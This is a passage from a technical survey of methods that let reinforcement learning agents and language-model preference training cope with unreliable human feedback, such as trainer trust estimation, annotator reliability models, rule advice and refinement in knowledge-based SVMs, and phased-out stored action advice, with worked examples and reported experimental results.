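Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for comparisons in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each trainer k a trust value αₖ:

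P(trainer k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−αₖ(r_A − r_B)])

A trainer with a positive αₖ tends to prefer the better behaviour, one with a negative αₖ tends to prefer the worse, and one with an αₖ of zero chooses at random. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves each product αₖ(r_A − r_B) the same, so the probabilities don't change either. Both versions fit the data equally well, but an agent that adopts the wrong one learns to do the opposite of the task.

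An agent needs information beyond the labels to tell whether a trainer is mostly right or mostly wrong. Yamagata and colleagues' agent uses the environment reward. Test questions with known answers also work, and a few are enough. A trainer with a C of 0.8 has a 94% probability of getting most of five questions right, and one with a C of 0.2 has the same probability of getting most of them wrong. Measuring C precisely takes more questions, since even 100 leave a standard error of 0.04. Questions with known answers can also be difficult to find for human preferences, because such data lack true labels, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out. And if the questions cover only squares from which the trainer can see the exit, they won't reveal mistakes about the other squares.

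### Finding the odd one out

The remaining option is to assume that most trainers are competent. With three trainers, almost everything else can then be inferred from how often each pair agrees. For example, if their errors are independent and their consistencies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, trainers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 34%, and 2 and 3 on 38%.

For each trainer, let d = 2C − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. For any two trainers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their d values. The three rates above therefore give

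d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = −0.32, d₂d₃ = −0.24

so d₁² = 0.48 × (−0.32) / (−0.24) = 0.64, and d₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The consistencies must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 or their mirror image, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If most trainers are competent, the first set is correct and trainer 3 is the odd one out. Two trainers would not be enough, because many pairs of consistencies produce the same rate of agreement.

This calculation is a simple case of Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which allows a different error rate for each true answer. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that three annotators who label enough of the same data are generally sufficient to estimate these error rates too, although the estimates could have the labels swapped.

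Hosseini and colleagues examined how much their algorithm depends on most trainers being reliable. It starts with equal trust in everyone and no reward differences, so its first update follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable trainers and one who tended to prefer the worse behaviour, it always found the correct direction. It never did when three of the four trainers tended to prefer the worse behaviour. When the algorithm instead began with large random reward differences, it found the correct direction in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority.

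With a reliable majority, an inverted trainer can help the agent learn. In a simulated walking task with five trainers and 500 comparisons, the agent's final reward was 533 with two reliable trainers, two who chose at random and one inverted trainer. Replacing the inverted trainer with a third random one lowered the reward to 263. The advantage appeared in three of four such pairings and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

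A shared misconception defeats the method even if every trainer is right more often than not. Suppose a pillar hides the exit from trainers 1 and 2 on the same three of the ten squares, and they are right everywhere else. Trainer 3 can see the exit but makes random errors 20% of the time. Trainers 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees with trainer 3 on 62% of the labels. The formula then gives this result:

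| Trainer | True consistency | Consistency inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The formula makes the best trainer look like the worst because it assumes that trainers' errors are independent given the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Adding more trainers whose view is blocked by the same pillar would only strengthen the false result, though an environment reward could still expose the error.

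### Right in some places, wrong in others

A single C can be accurate and still mislead the agent. For the misinformed trainer who is always right on seven squares and always wrong on three, Yamagata and colleagues' method would find values near 1 and 0 and average them to about 0.7. The agent would then trust the trainer too little on the seven squares and too much on the other three. For future work, Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states. This would help if the groups separated the states the trainer gets wrong from the rest, but each estimate would be based on fewer labels.

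*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) introduces REPaIR, an algorithm that estimates the reliability of the labels for each action in each state separately. For each labelled action, REPaIR records the highest total environment reward of any attempt that included it, and scales this from 0 for the lowest value on record to 1 for the highest. The result is its trust in a "right" label, and 1 minus the result is its trust in a "wrong" label. REPaIR keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and ignores the rest. If a trainer wrongly criticises "left" on square 3, one attempt that includes this step and earns a very high total reward is enough to reverse the criticism.

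The same rule can reverse correct criticism of a small mistake. In the simulated task, success earned 100 points and each step subtracted 1. An otherwise perfect attempt with a two-step detour therefore scores only about 2 points below the best, in a range of more than 100. If a trainer correctly labels the detour "wrong", trust in that label is about 0.02, and policy shaping reverses labels with trust below 0.05.

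Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a task that involved placing four objects in one bin and two in another. They compared ordinary policy shaping, at ten values of C, with a version that added REPaIR and kept C at 0.8. When the labels were correct in 40% of states, REPaIR did significantly better than all ten. When every label was correct, it did better than six and worse than three. They also tested a real robot that had to grasp a cup, using labels from a camera whose view the arm sometimes blocked. REPaIR had the highest average, but with only five runs per method, the differences were not significant.

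Consistently wrong guidance remains the harder case. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) estimated how much to trust the recommended actions in each state, based on how consistent the advice was and what rewards followed. In a small grid with bad advice on one square, this sped up learning when the bad advice varied. When the bad advice was the same every time, the method had no discernible advantage over gradually trusting all advice less. Adding simulated signs of hesitation solved the problem, but a person who is confidently wrong might not hesitate.

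A trainer's reliability can also change over time, for example when they get tired. Yamagata and colleagues' agent gradually gives older estimates of C less weight, but it keeps the old labels in its counts and interprets them with the current C. If a good trainer becomes careless, the agent also discounts the labels that trainer gave earlier.

Deep Policy Shaping, which Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz introduced in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, instead reduces the trainer's influence on a fixed schedule. It is designed for tasks where the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so labels for a given state cannot accumulate. A neural network learns from the labels to predict which actions are good in similar states. As training continues, the algorithm forces these predictions toward 50%, so all labels, good and bad, eventually lose their influence. The algorithm does not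 estimate C. In tests on a simulated robot arm, the researchers supplied the true value and spread the errors evenly over all states. When all labels were correct, total reward averaged over 100 random settings was 16% higher than without a trainer. When only 75% or 60% of labels were correct, the difference was not significant.

### Rating the people who train language models

Datasets for training language models often contain comparisons from hundreds of people, and there is usually no environment reward to check them against. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model's own preferences instead. If an annotator's reliability is η and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability p of being the better answer, the probability that the label is correct is

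w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 picks an answer to which the model assigns a 10% probability of being better. The estimated probability that the label is correct, w, is then 0.31, so training mostly pushes the model towards the other answer. The method then sets the annotator's reliability to the average w of all their labels. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational answers, by up to 7.0 percentage points.

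Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reliabilities, but only if the model's preferences already match the true ones perfectly. In practice, the model learns its preferences from the same annotators. If most of them favour long answers, the model can learn to favour them too, and annotators who disagree will look unreliable. The method also starts the reliabilities between 0.5 and 1, which assumes that annotators are better than chance.

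In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They estimate how often each annotator gives each label (A, tie or B) for each true preference. The average reliability was 0.646, where random choice would give 0.33. Most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a low score was not good evidence that an annotator was unreliable.

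The method classified 29% of the comparisons as ties and removed them from the training data. When all annotators counted equally, 12% were classified as ties. The method also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. These changes raised the win rate of one version of Llama 3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With the same training method, a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

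Both methods assume that each comparison has one true answer, so they cannot distinguish someone who keeps making a mistake from someone with an unusual but legitimate preference. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing such a person's labels could override a valid minority view.

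## Rule advice that the learner can correct or discard

*Rule advice* is an if-then statement that covers many states, such as "if the exit is on your left, step left". A label such as "wrong" covers only one action in one state, so a single rule can replace thousands of labels. But any mistake in a rule is systematic, because the rule gives the same bad advice in every state where it is wrong.

Rules also make some mistakes easier to catch. Experience from any state a rule covers is evidence about that rule, so the agent doesn't have to keep returning to one state to discover that its trainer was wrong. And a rule can be partly right. A coach who tells a soccer player to shoot from within 25 metres may be right about shooting but wrong about the distance. The player can obey the rule, discard it or correct the distance.

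### Rules inside a neural network

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a method that lets a person watch a Q-learning agent and give it advice at any point in its training. The person writes the advice in a simple programming language, and the method turns each rule into new parts of the neural network that estimates the agent's Q-values.

Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on a 1994 forerunner of this method, gives an example from a video game. If an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east and then north. To represent the first step, the method adds a *hidden unit*, a small element that adds up weighted inputs and becomes active when the sum is high enough. Suppose each of the two conditions contributes 4 to the sum when it is true, and the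 unit's activity is

1 / (1 + e^−(sum − 6))

The unit's activity is then 0.88 if both conditions are true and 0.12 if only one is. A connection from this unit to the output for "move east" raises that action's Q-value whenever the unit is active. A second unit becomes active when the first was active a moment ago and the agent has just moved east, and it raises the Q-value of moving north.

From then on, Q-learning adjusts the weights of the new connections along with all the others. If moving east keeps turning out badly, the connection weakens until the rule has no effect. If only the enemy matters, the weights can change to reflect that too.

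In the 1994 experiments, agents without advice earned an average total reward of 1.32. Agents that received one of four helpful rules after 1,000 attempts earned between 1.72 and 2.01 after 2,000 more attempts. The effects matched the content of the rules. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number of captured enemies from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice on what to do when surrounded raised survival time from 32.7 to 46.2 steps. Agents ended up with about the same reward whether they got the advice at the start, after 1,000 attempts or after 2,000.

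These results show little about the effect of mistaken advice, since all four rules were helpful. According to Nandivada's slides, Q-learning should "wash out" poor advice, but they report no test of this. The summary of the 1996 paper also mentions gains only from good advice. The evidence on poor advice appears to come from Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) cites the thesis for the claim that an agent can recover from poor advice reasonably quickly.

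Even if the agent corrects a rule, the person who gave it can't easily find out how. Suppose training changes the two weights from 4 and 4 to 7 for the enemy and 2.5 for the obstacle. The unit's activity is now 0.73 with only an enemy and 0.03 with only an obstacle, so the rule has more or less become "if an enemy is near to the west, move east". A person can still work this out from two weights. But training can also give the unit small weights from many other inputs, and other hidden units influence the same Q-value, so the corrected rule is spread over the whole network. Researchers have developed methods for extracting rules from such networks, but these add further approximation.

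### Advice that stays in place

Kuhlmann and colleagues kept the rules separate from what the agent learns. Their agents played keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents on a 20 by 20 metre field. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to a teammate, and the team earns a reward for every moment it keeps possession. A fixed component checks which rules apply, then adds 2 to the score of each recommended action and subtracts 2 from the score of each discouraged one. The agent chooses an action by adding these scores to its own learned values.

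The fixed component never changes, but the agent can "unlearn" a bad rule by learning values that cancel it out. If holding the ball is really worth 10 and a rule adds 2, the learned value settles at 8. This resembles Wiewiora's result for potential-based bonuses, where a person's advice acts as a first guess that experience can overwrite. One difference is that the rules can refer to features that the learned component lacks. If the agent cannot tell where a rule applies, it cannot subtract exactly 2 there and nothing elsewhere, so part of the error may remain.

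The researchers tested four rules that they had thought of while watching the players, with five training runs for each. Three of the rules helped:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there.
- Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the way.

The fourth rule, against passing along the edge of the field, sounded just as sensible, but it appeared to help in only one of the five runs. None of the rules was deliberately wrong.

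Combinations of rules usually worked less well than single rules, but still better than no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that rules may cancel each other out. If no opponent is within 8 metres and the way to a teammate is clear, the first rule adds 2 to holding and the third adds 2 to passing, so the difference between the two actions is the same as without advice. Two useful rules can therefore give inconsistent guidance when both apply.

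Translating advice into a formal language can introduce further errors. Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted people to give advice in ordinary English, but their parser at the time translated only about a third of new sentences without mistakes. Correct advice could therefore reach the agent as a wrong rule.

### The price of breaking a rule

Another family of methods, developed in the early 2000s, makes the conflict between a rule and the data explicit. A *support vector method* fits a formula to a set of examples. In the simplest case, its output is a weighted sum of the features x that describe a situation, f(x) = w·x + b, and the learner chooses the weights w and the offset b. *Knowledge-based* support vector methods also accept rules of the form

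if Bx ≤ d, then f(x) ≥ β

The inequalities Bx ≤ d define the region where the rule applies. In a soccer game, for example, they could require the goal to be at most 15 metres away.

A region contains infinitely many points, but because the formula is a weighted sum, the learner only needs to make sure that the rule holds at the worst one. Take the rule "if x ≤ 3, then f(x) ≥ 1", with a single feature x and f(x) = wx + b. It holds everywhere in the region exactly when w ≤ 0 and 3w + b ≥ 1. The second condition is the rule at x = 3, and the first ensures that the output gets no lower as x decreases. The general version works the same way, with one auxiliary number for each inequality in the rule. These numbers form a vector u ≥ 0 that must satisfy

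B′u + w = 0 and b − d′u ≥ β

where the prime mark means that rows and columns are swapped. In the example, u is −w.

If the rule is wrong, these conditions may be incompatible with the data. The learner therefore gets *slack variables*, which measure how far it departs from each condition, and it pays a price for using them. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the quantity that the learner minimizes:

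model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit

Here C is the penalty for errors on the data and is unrelated to the trainer's consistency. The other penalty, μ, sets the weight given to the advice.

Suppose a rule demands an output of at least 1 in some region, but n examples from that region have a value of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the learner gives the whole region a single output f, and ignore the model size. For f between 0 and 1, the cost is

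C·n·f + μ·(1 − f)

Let C be 10 and μ be 100. With five examples, the penalty is 50 for obeying the rule (f = 1) and 100 for fitting the data (f = 0), so the learner obeys. With twenty examples, the penalty for obeying rises to 200 while the penalty for fitting the data stays at 100, so the learner breaks the rule. The switch is sudden, at μ/C = 10 examples, because the penalty is linear in f and therefore always lowest at f = 0 or f = 1.

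If some examples support the rule, the learner breaks it once the contradicting examples outnumber the supporting ones by more than μ/C. This margin can protect a correct rule from a good deal of random noise in the data, but it also protects a wrong rule when data are scarce. The right value of μ depends on how good the advice is, which is usually unknown.

### "Prefer shooting to passing"

In reinforcement learning, f(x) can stand for the Q-value of an action. An early version of the method accepted rules such as "if the goal is at most 15 metres away and the angle between the goalie and the centre of the goal is at least 25 degrees, then the Q-value of shooting is at least 1". A soccer coach may know when to shoot, but not what number to put on it. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*,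 therefore let people state a preference between two actions:

if Bx ≤ d, then Q(preferred action) − Q(other action) ≥ β

The learner now has to fit the Q-values of all actions together, since each rule connects two of them.

Maclin and colleagues tested the method on BreakAway, a simulated soccer game in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalie. The attackers earn 2 for a goal and 0 for a missed shot, and lose 1 if the ball goes out of bounds, the goalie takes it or time runs out. Attackers that choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games. One group of learners received the shooting rule as a preference for shooting over all other actions, along with a similar rule about when to pass. Another group received six rules about the Q-values of individual actions, and a third received no advice.

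After 25,000 games, the learners with preference advice earned significantly more reward than both other groups, averaged over ten runs. The advice format may not be the only cause, because the two advised groups received somewhat different rules. Maclin and colleagues did not test wrong advice, so the experiment shows that people's rules can help, but not how well the slack variables protect the learner from wrong ones.

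With Maclin and colleagues' settings, the protection would come from gradually reducing the penalty for breaking a rule. They divided C by the number of examples, so the learner weighed the advice against its average error on the data, and playing more games did not automatically give the data more weight. If 10% of all examples contradict a rule, following it incurs a data penalty of 10 in the simplified calculation above, however many games the agent has played. The main penalty for breaking a rule started at 100, so the rule would have prevailed forever if that penalty had stayed the same. But it shrank by a factor of e^(−1/2500) with every game and fell below 10 after about 5,800 games. If only 1% of examples contradict the rule, the data outweigh it after about 11,500 games.

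This fading follows a fixed schedule, like that of the weight ξ in PIES, whether or not the rule is good. By the end of the experiment, the penalty had fallen to about 1/22,000 of its original value, so the advice itself had almost no influence. The advised learners' remaining lead probably came from useful experience they had gathered while following the advice.

*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) contrasts the fading penalty with the approach of Kuhlmann and colleagues, whose agents have to learn values that cancel out bad advice. An agent with a fading penalty does not have to detect wrong rules, but it also loses direct guidance from good ones, including rules about situations it has rarely encountered.

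The soccer research does include a test with unsuitable advice, although a computer produced it. Torrey and colleagues trained agents on one soccer game and reused what they had learned in another. One method started agents in the new game with the old Q-values, while the other used those values only to generate preference rules, which the agents could override. The new game was a version of BreakAway with three attackers, a defender and a goalie. Agents that copied Q-values from keepaway, which has no goal to shoot at, performed worse from the start and needed about half of the 3,000 training games to recover. Agents that received the same knowledge as advice did slightly better than agents without it. With knowledge from a third game, about moving the ball down the field, copying again hurt performance and advice made no significant difference.

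This is good evidence that soft rules limit the damage from poorly suited guidance. But those agents received many machine-made preferences, some useful and some not. A person's single confident mistake about when to shoot could have a different effect.

### Repairing the rule

Slack variables let a learner depart from a rule, but they do not change the region where the rule applies. Suppose the corridor from the first section has a second exit beyond square 10 that also gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is better on squares 1 to 5 and going right is better on squares 6 to 10. A trainer who misjudges the distance gives the rule that going left is worth at least 0.05 more than going right on squares 1 to 8. The rule is correct on squares 1 to 5 and wrong on squares 6 to 8. On square 8, going left is worth about 0.15 less than going right.

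A learner can fit the data from square 8 by accepting a shortfall of 0.20. But this shortfall is then allowed across the whole region, so the weakened rule only requires left to be no more than 0.15 worse than right on each of the eight squares. An agent with little experience of square 3 no longer gets useful guidance there, even though the trainer was right about that square. It would be better to keep the recommendation and reduce the region to squares 1 to 5.

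Maclin, Wild and colleagues, in *Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming* (2007), gave the learner this option. Their method replaces the rule's condition with

Bx ≤ d − δ

and adds a price ρ for every unit of δ to the quantity that the learner minimizes. In the corridor, the condition "square ≤ 8" becomes "square ≤ 5" with δ = 3. The learner can now choose between misfitting the data, weakening the rule's recommendation and moving its boundary. Changing the content of a piece of advice in this way is called *advice refinement*. The person can read the change directly from δ, so a mistake that a neural network would have corrected invisibly comes back to its source as a specific number.

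Maclin and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a known answer. Each example had ten features with random values between 0 and 1, of which only the first two mattered. An example was positive if

3f₁ − 4f₂ + 0.5 > 0

The good rule matched this almost exactly. The bad rule classified an example as positive whenever the expression was at least −1, so its threshold was off by 1.0. It covered about 74% of all possible examples and misclassified nearly a third of those. The learners received 10 to 200 training examples, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

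The researchers compared three learners that handled the bad rule differently. The first had to use the rule, because the lowest penalty it could choose for breaking it was 1,000. The second could also choose a penalty of zero and ignore the rule. The third could refine the rule. All three selected their settings by *cross-validation*, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the training examples and checking the result on the remaining tenth. The table includes the results of a second experiment with DNA.

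| Learner | Artificial data, threshold off by 1.0 | DNA, thresholds far too low |
|---|---|---|
| Has to use the rule | Worse than without advice | Much worse than without advice |
| Can ignore the rule | Same as without advice | Same as without advice |
| Can refine the rule | Soon as good as with the correct rule | As good as with the original rule |

On the artificial data, the learner that had to use the rule did significantly worse (in the statistical sense) than the learner without advice when given 100 or more training examples. With that much data, the learner without advice could find a good formula, while the bad rule still limited the other learner.

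The second learner avoided this harm but gained nothing, because it also ignored the parts of the rule that were right. The bad rule used the two relevant features and gave them the correct relative importance. A learner without advice has to determine ten weights and an offset from the data, whereas one that starts from the bad rule only has to correct one threshold. The refining learner did so, and its average δ soon came close to 1.

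This test suited the method well because the researchers introduced the kind of error that moving a boundary can repair and added no noise to the data. In other experiments with noise, they got similar results but needed more examples.

### Learning from poor rules about DNA

The second experiment used real data: 106 DNA sequences of 57 letters each. Half contain a *promoter*, a stretch of DNA that marks where a cell should start reading a gene. Maclin and colleagues combined several older rules from biologists into one. Under the combined rule, a sequence counts as a promoter if at least five of seven particular letters appear in one region and at least four of eight conditions hold in another.

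To make the rule worse, the researchers lowered both thresholds to 2. In random DNA, with all four letters equally common, the original rule would match about one sequence in 225. The worse rule would match nearly half of all sequences, so it does little to distinguish promoters from other sequences.

The learner that refined the poor rule had the lowest average error, but its lead over learners with the original rule was not statistically significant. In about 60% of cases, it raised both thresholds by 2 to 3, bringing them close to the original values of 5 and 4. In the other cases, it made one threshold strict and left the other at 2, a repair its designers had not had in mind. Maclin and colleagues took this as a hint that a good rule might focus on one region and be lenient about the other.

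Groups of neural networks with built-in rules had achieved lower error on the same dataset than the most readable method. Maclin and Shavlik's advice-taking agent developed from this neural network approach.

### Tilting the boundary

Moving a boundary cannot repair every rule. If a doctor's rule uses only blood sugar but the risk also depends on body weight, no single threshold for blood sugar is correct for everyone. Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, in *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs* (2011), extended the method so that the learner can also change the coefficients in a rule's condition:

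(D − F)x ≤ d − f

D plays the same role as B above. The correction f moves the boundaries of the region, and F rotates them. For example, the learner could turn "glucose is at least 126" into "glucose plus twice the body mass index is at least 190". Someone with a body mass index of 40 would then meet the condition at a glucose level of 110, and someone with an index of 30 at 130.

Kunapuli and colleagues' learner can also extend a rule's region towards uncertain cases, where advice is more useful. In the older methods, a cautious rule that covers only clear cases may have no effect, because the data alone already lead to the same answer there.

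They tested the method on medical data from 768 Pima Indian women. The task was to predict who would develop diabetes within five years. The six rules came from medical guidelines and research. One predicts no diabetes if glucose is at most 126. Another predicts diabetes if a woman is at least 31 and has a family history score of at least 0.5. For a 40-year-old with a glucose level of 110 and a family history score of 0.8, the two rules contradict each other. Soft constraints can handle this because the learner can break or change either rule, depending on the data.

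Without refinement, the rules helped when there were about 30 training examples, but they helped less as the data grew. Refining the rules helped the learners do better from few examples and also end up with a lower error. The unrefined rules may have added little once there was enough data to learn from, whereas the refined rules had incorporated information from the data.

In the second test, people practised judging whether a defensive tower in the strategy game Wargus would survive an attack, then entered their advice as rules through a graphical interface. Two of their rules were that the tower falls if at least three foot soldiers attack and there is no moat, and that it falls if there are at least five archers. Each situation had 80 features, and the learners received up to 100 examples. Learners that could rotate the rules' boundaries made significantly fewer errors than those that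 could only move them or could not refine the rules at all.

This experiment is closer to real human guidance than one in which researchers alter a rule on purpose. But nobody knew in advance which rules were wrong or by how much, so the experiment can't show whether the learner found the players' actual mistakes. A change to one rule may improve predictions by compensating for an error in another.

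Rotation also makes the result harder to understand, because a rotated boundary can involve every feature in the data, while a new threshold is a single number. To show how the rule about age and family history had changed, Kunapuli and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to approximate the refined rule. People therefore need an additional method to find out what the learner has done with their advice, which is also part of the problem with neural networks.

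### The cost of refinement

All the refinement experiments are classification tasks, in which the learner receives situations with correct answers and has to predict the answers for new ones. None involves an agent that acts and learns from rewards. Maclin and colleagues named soccer advice as a next step in 2007, but Kunapuli and colleagues' experiments in 2011 were again classification tasks, including the one from a video game.

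The results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where an agent collects its own data and a rule influences which actions it tries. If a coach wrongly advises against shooting from 20 metres, an agent that follows the rule gets few examples of such shots and has little basis for correcting the rule. In a classification task, the examples do not depend on the advice, so the DNA dataset contains the same sequences whether the biologists were right or wrong.

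The other reason is that the agent has no correct answers, only its own Q-value estimates. Early in training, a player may miss most shots from 12 metres because it has not yet learned to choose a good moment. Refining the rule from this data could then reduce a correct limit of 15 metres to 10. The player would shoot less often from 12 metres and might not discover that the original rule was right. A fading penalty for breaking the rule does not solve this problem, because the unreliable data gains influence as the penalty shrinks. Delaying refinement until the estimates are stable would help, but by then the agent needs the advice less.

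Refinement also requires more settings. In the 2007 experiments, the learner without advice chose among six combinations of settings, and the refining learner among 90. Each combination required ten rounds of training for the cross-validation. With very little data, which is when advice is most valuable, the learner may choose settings that just happen to fit a few examples. It also can't correct a rule unless some of the examples lie in the part of the region where the rule is wrong.

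The optimization can also miss the best solution. The correction δ and the auxiliary numbers u are multiplied together, so ordinary linear programming cannot find the best values of both. The 2007 method instead solves for u with δ fixed, then for δ with u fixed, and repeats until the values settle. The quantity being minimized never increases from one round to the next, but the procedure may stop at a *local optimum*, where neither step alone brings an improvement although a different combination would be better. Kunapuli and colleagues added a second procedure that adjusts both together, but it too guarantees only a local optimum.

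The formulas show how this could lead a learner to discard a rule that it could have repaired. The first step holds the rule fixed. If the rule fits the data badly enough, that step sets u to zero and accepts the penalty for the slack. In the second step, δ then has no effect on the constraint, because it appears there only as a product with u. The objective is therefore minimized at δ = 0, and the procedure ends with the original rule unchanged and ignored.

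## Action advice that is stored, tested and dropped

A learner that cannot repair a piece of advice can still stop following it. The simplest way to do this is to use each recommendation once and then forget it. If someone mistakenly says "step right" on square 3 of the corridor, the agent loses only two steps. But a correct recommendation also helps only once, so the person has to repeat it whenever the agent returns to that square. An agent that remembers recommendations saves the person this work, but it also follows the mistaken ones again.

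Memory can turn a random error into a systematic one. If a careless trainer advises on square 3 ten times, most of the answers will usually be "left", which is correct. But if an agent stores the first answer and never asks again, and that answer happens to be "right", it will step right every time it reaches square 3. The agent then can't reach the exit from any of squares 3 to 10, because every route from them passes through square 3.

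### Stuck in the valley

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues observed this problem on Mountain Car in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They divided the car's positions and speeds into 400 states and simulated a trainer based on their earlier trial with students. The trainer responded on 47% of steps, and 95% of its recommendations were correct. The agent stored each recommendation, and the trainer never advised on the same state twice.

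At first, an agent that always followed its stored advice did better than one without a trainer, but after a few attempts it got worse, and eventually it could not solve the task at all. The car has to build up momentum over many steps, so a few wrong pushes do little harm. But the agent kept adding wrong recommendations to its memory until the car could no longer gain enough speed. In a comparable experiment, the agent collected about 255 recommendations, of which about 13 would be wrong at this error rate.

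### Following advice less and less

One solution would be to find and delete the wrong recommendations. Yamagata and colleagues' agent estimated its trainers' reliability while it was still learning, so Bignold and colleagues are too pessimistic when they argue that finding wrong advice requires a full solution to the task, which would make a learning agent unnecessary. But it is simpler to phase out all advice, good and bad, as PIES does with its fading weight.

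Bignold and colleagues used *probabilistic policy reuse*, a technique from 2006. The agent always follows a new recommendation when it arrives. When it returns to the same state, it follows the stored recommendation with 80% probability and otherwise makes its usual ε-greedy choice. This probability falls by 5% with every attempt. If that means percentage points, the stored advice has no influence after 16 attempts. If it means 5% of the current value, the probability falls below 10% after 41 attempts.

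In the corridor, this is enough to get past the wrong recommendation on square 3. An untrained agent ignores the advice 20% of the time and then goes left half the time, so it needs about ten visits to get past the square. Q-learning also values each step by the best action that could follow, regardless of the advice there, so the agent can learn that "left" is better on square 3 while it is still mostly going right.

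The table shows the results for three simulated trainers who recommended actions.

| Trainer | Correct | Responds | Advice used once | Advice stored and phased out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | Very fast learning | Equally fast |
| Realistic | 95% | 47% | Faster than without a trainer | Almost as fast as with perfect advice |
| Pessimistic | 47% | 24% | Better than with stored advice | Worse than with advice used once |

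With the realistic trainer, storing advice also reduced the number of recommendations from about 134,590 to 255 per experiment. Storage helped with one trainer and hurt with another because it lets both correct and wrong advice guide more of the agent's steps. When the agent used each piece of the realistic trainer's advice only once, correct advice guided about 45% of its steps and wrong advice 2%. In a state with stored advice, these figures started at about 76% and 4%. For the pessimistic trainer, storage raised correct guidance from 11% to 38% and wrong guidance from 12% to 42%.

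Phasing out perfect advice can slow the agent, because it sometimes ignores the advice. In the corridor, an untrained agent starting from square 10 would need about 12 steps instead of 10. The effect was small in the Mountain Car experiments. Perfect recommendations worked equally well whether or not the agent phased them out, and an agent that received perfect scores learned slightly more slowly when it stored them.

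The schedule can also be too slow. When the trainer advised only on the bottom of the valley, the agent ended up behaving worse than an agent without a trainer. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the agent had not yet learned to ignore the advice after its initial benefit. The same happened when the trainer gave this advice as three rules instead of 45 separate recommendations.

Trainers may dislike the method. *Newtonian Action Advice* reports that people became more frustrated when an agent followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. The paper's own agent always follows stored advice until the person replaces it. In a trial with 24 people, participants found this agent less frustrating and more intelligent than one that used policy shaping. But this design makes the person responsible for noticing every mistake. When a simulated trainer gave advice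 on only 20% of steps, an agent that followed each recommendation for five steps kept bumping into walls for many attempts.

### Advice for similar situations

In tasks with continuous measurements, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to apply stored advice to similar states. This creates another source of error, because advice that is correct for one state can be wrong for a similar one. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) combined policy reuse with a model that generalises advice, and reported that the model's accuracy greatly affected how fast the agent learned and whether it settled on a good policy.

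In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced coarse groups of states with a neural network that compares the last 16 states with earlier situations. If the current and earlier situations are similar enough, the agent combines up to five stored pieces of advice. On cart-pole, the agent reused advice about 28,000 times with the network, 6,032 times with groups and 18 times when states had to match exactly.

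The agents learned faster early on, but in a pendulum task with continuous actions, unsuitable stored advice seems to have hurt them later. On a simulated four-legged robot, a looser standard of similarity improved early results but then kept the agent from settling on a good policy. Liang and Cruz had also made the agent phase out advice more slowly. The method remained sensitive to errors when only 90% of the recommendations were correct, because the network checks whether situations are similar, not whether the advice is good.

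People can overgeneralise in the same way. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent learned a nearly optimal policy for the video game Kangaroo on its own, but learned much less well after researchers added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up".

### A trial period for each piece of advice

Bignold and colleagues' schedule treats all advice alike. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each piece of advice a trial period. Their agent played a version of Super Mario Brothers with advice that linked an object to an action, such as "jump over chasms". It followed each piece a set number of times and then relied on its own experience, so it could keep one good piece of advice among eight bad ones.

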